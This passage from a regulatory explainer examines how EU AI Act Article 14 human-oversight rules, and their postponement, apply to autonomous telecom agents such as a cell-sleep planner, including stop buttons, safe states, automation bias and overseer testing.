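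| AI used only to detect cyberattacks | No | The introductory text excludes it |

The cell-sleep planner's status is less clear than it appears in the table. If it put the wrong cells to sleep, people might be unable to call an ambulance, and the general definition includes components whose failure endangers health. A company could argue that the executor and the neighbouring cells prevent this, but that would make the executor's checks look more like a safety function. The Act would cover those checks only if they used AI, and PRGA's fixed rules may not count as AI. An Annex III system can also fall outside the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does only a narrow preparatory task.

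The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Telecom operators therefore have about a year before Article 14 applies to any of their systems. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An agent like Deutsche Telekom's may not keep this exemption for long, since the company told RCR Wireless that it expects new capabilities every six to nine months.

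### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 obliges the supplier to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
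- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

None of this requires a person to approve each action. The Act requires something close to that only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The Act has no similar rule for critical infrastructure, so an executor that commits most intents automatically could comply.

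A human gate would not be enough to comply, however, because an operator who sees only escalated cases can't notice or reverse the executor's bad decision to put a cell to sleep. The company would also need a display of automatic decisions, warnings when their results change, and a way to wake any cell by hand. In Baum and Laux's terms, Article 14 mainly requires a person on the loop, while a gate puts one in the loop for selected cases.

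The stop button needs care in a network because the network as a whole has no safe state. Suppose an operator stops a faulty planner at 3 a.m. while 200 cells are asleep. If the planner was also responsible for waking those cells, they will still be off when the morning's traffic arrives. Halting in a safe state would require waking the cells first or passing their wake times to a simpler program. NGMN's orderly shutdown is a better model for this than cutting off the planner's access.

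The company that uses a high-risk system has duties too. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and it must normally keep the system's logs for at least six months. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A telecom operator that builds its own agent for its own network can have the duties of both supplier and user.

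Article 14 sets no maximum waiting time, no limit on how many cases one person may receive and no minimum share of dangerous actions that an overseer must catch. Its clause on automation bias requires awareness, but there is little evidence that awareness alone leads people to reject more wrong advice. A company could meet that clause with a training course and still have operators who approve nearly everything. A regulator could use the article's word "effectively" against such a company, and planted test cases would be one way for the company to show that its oversight works.
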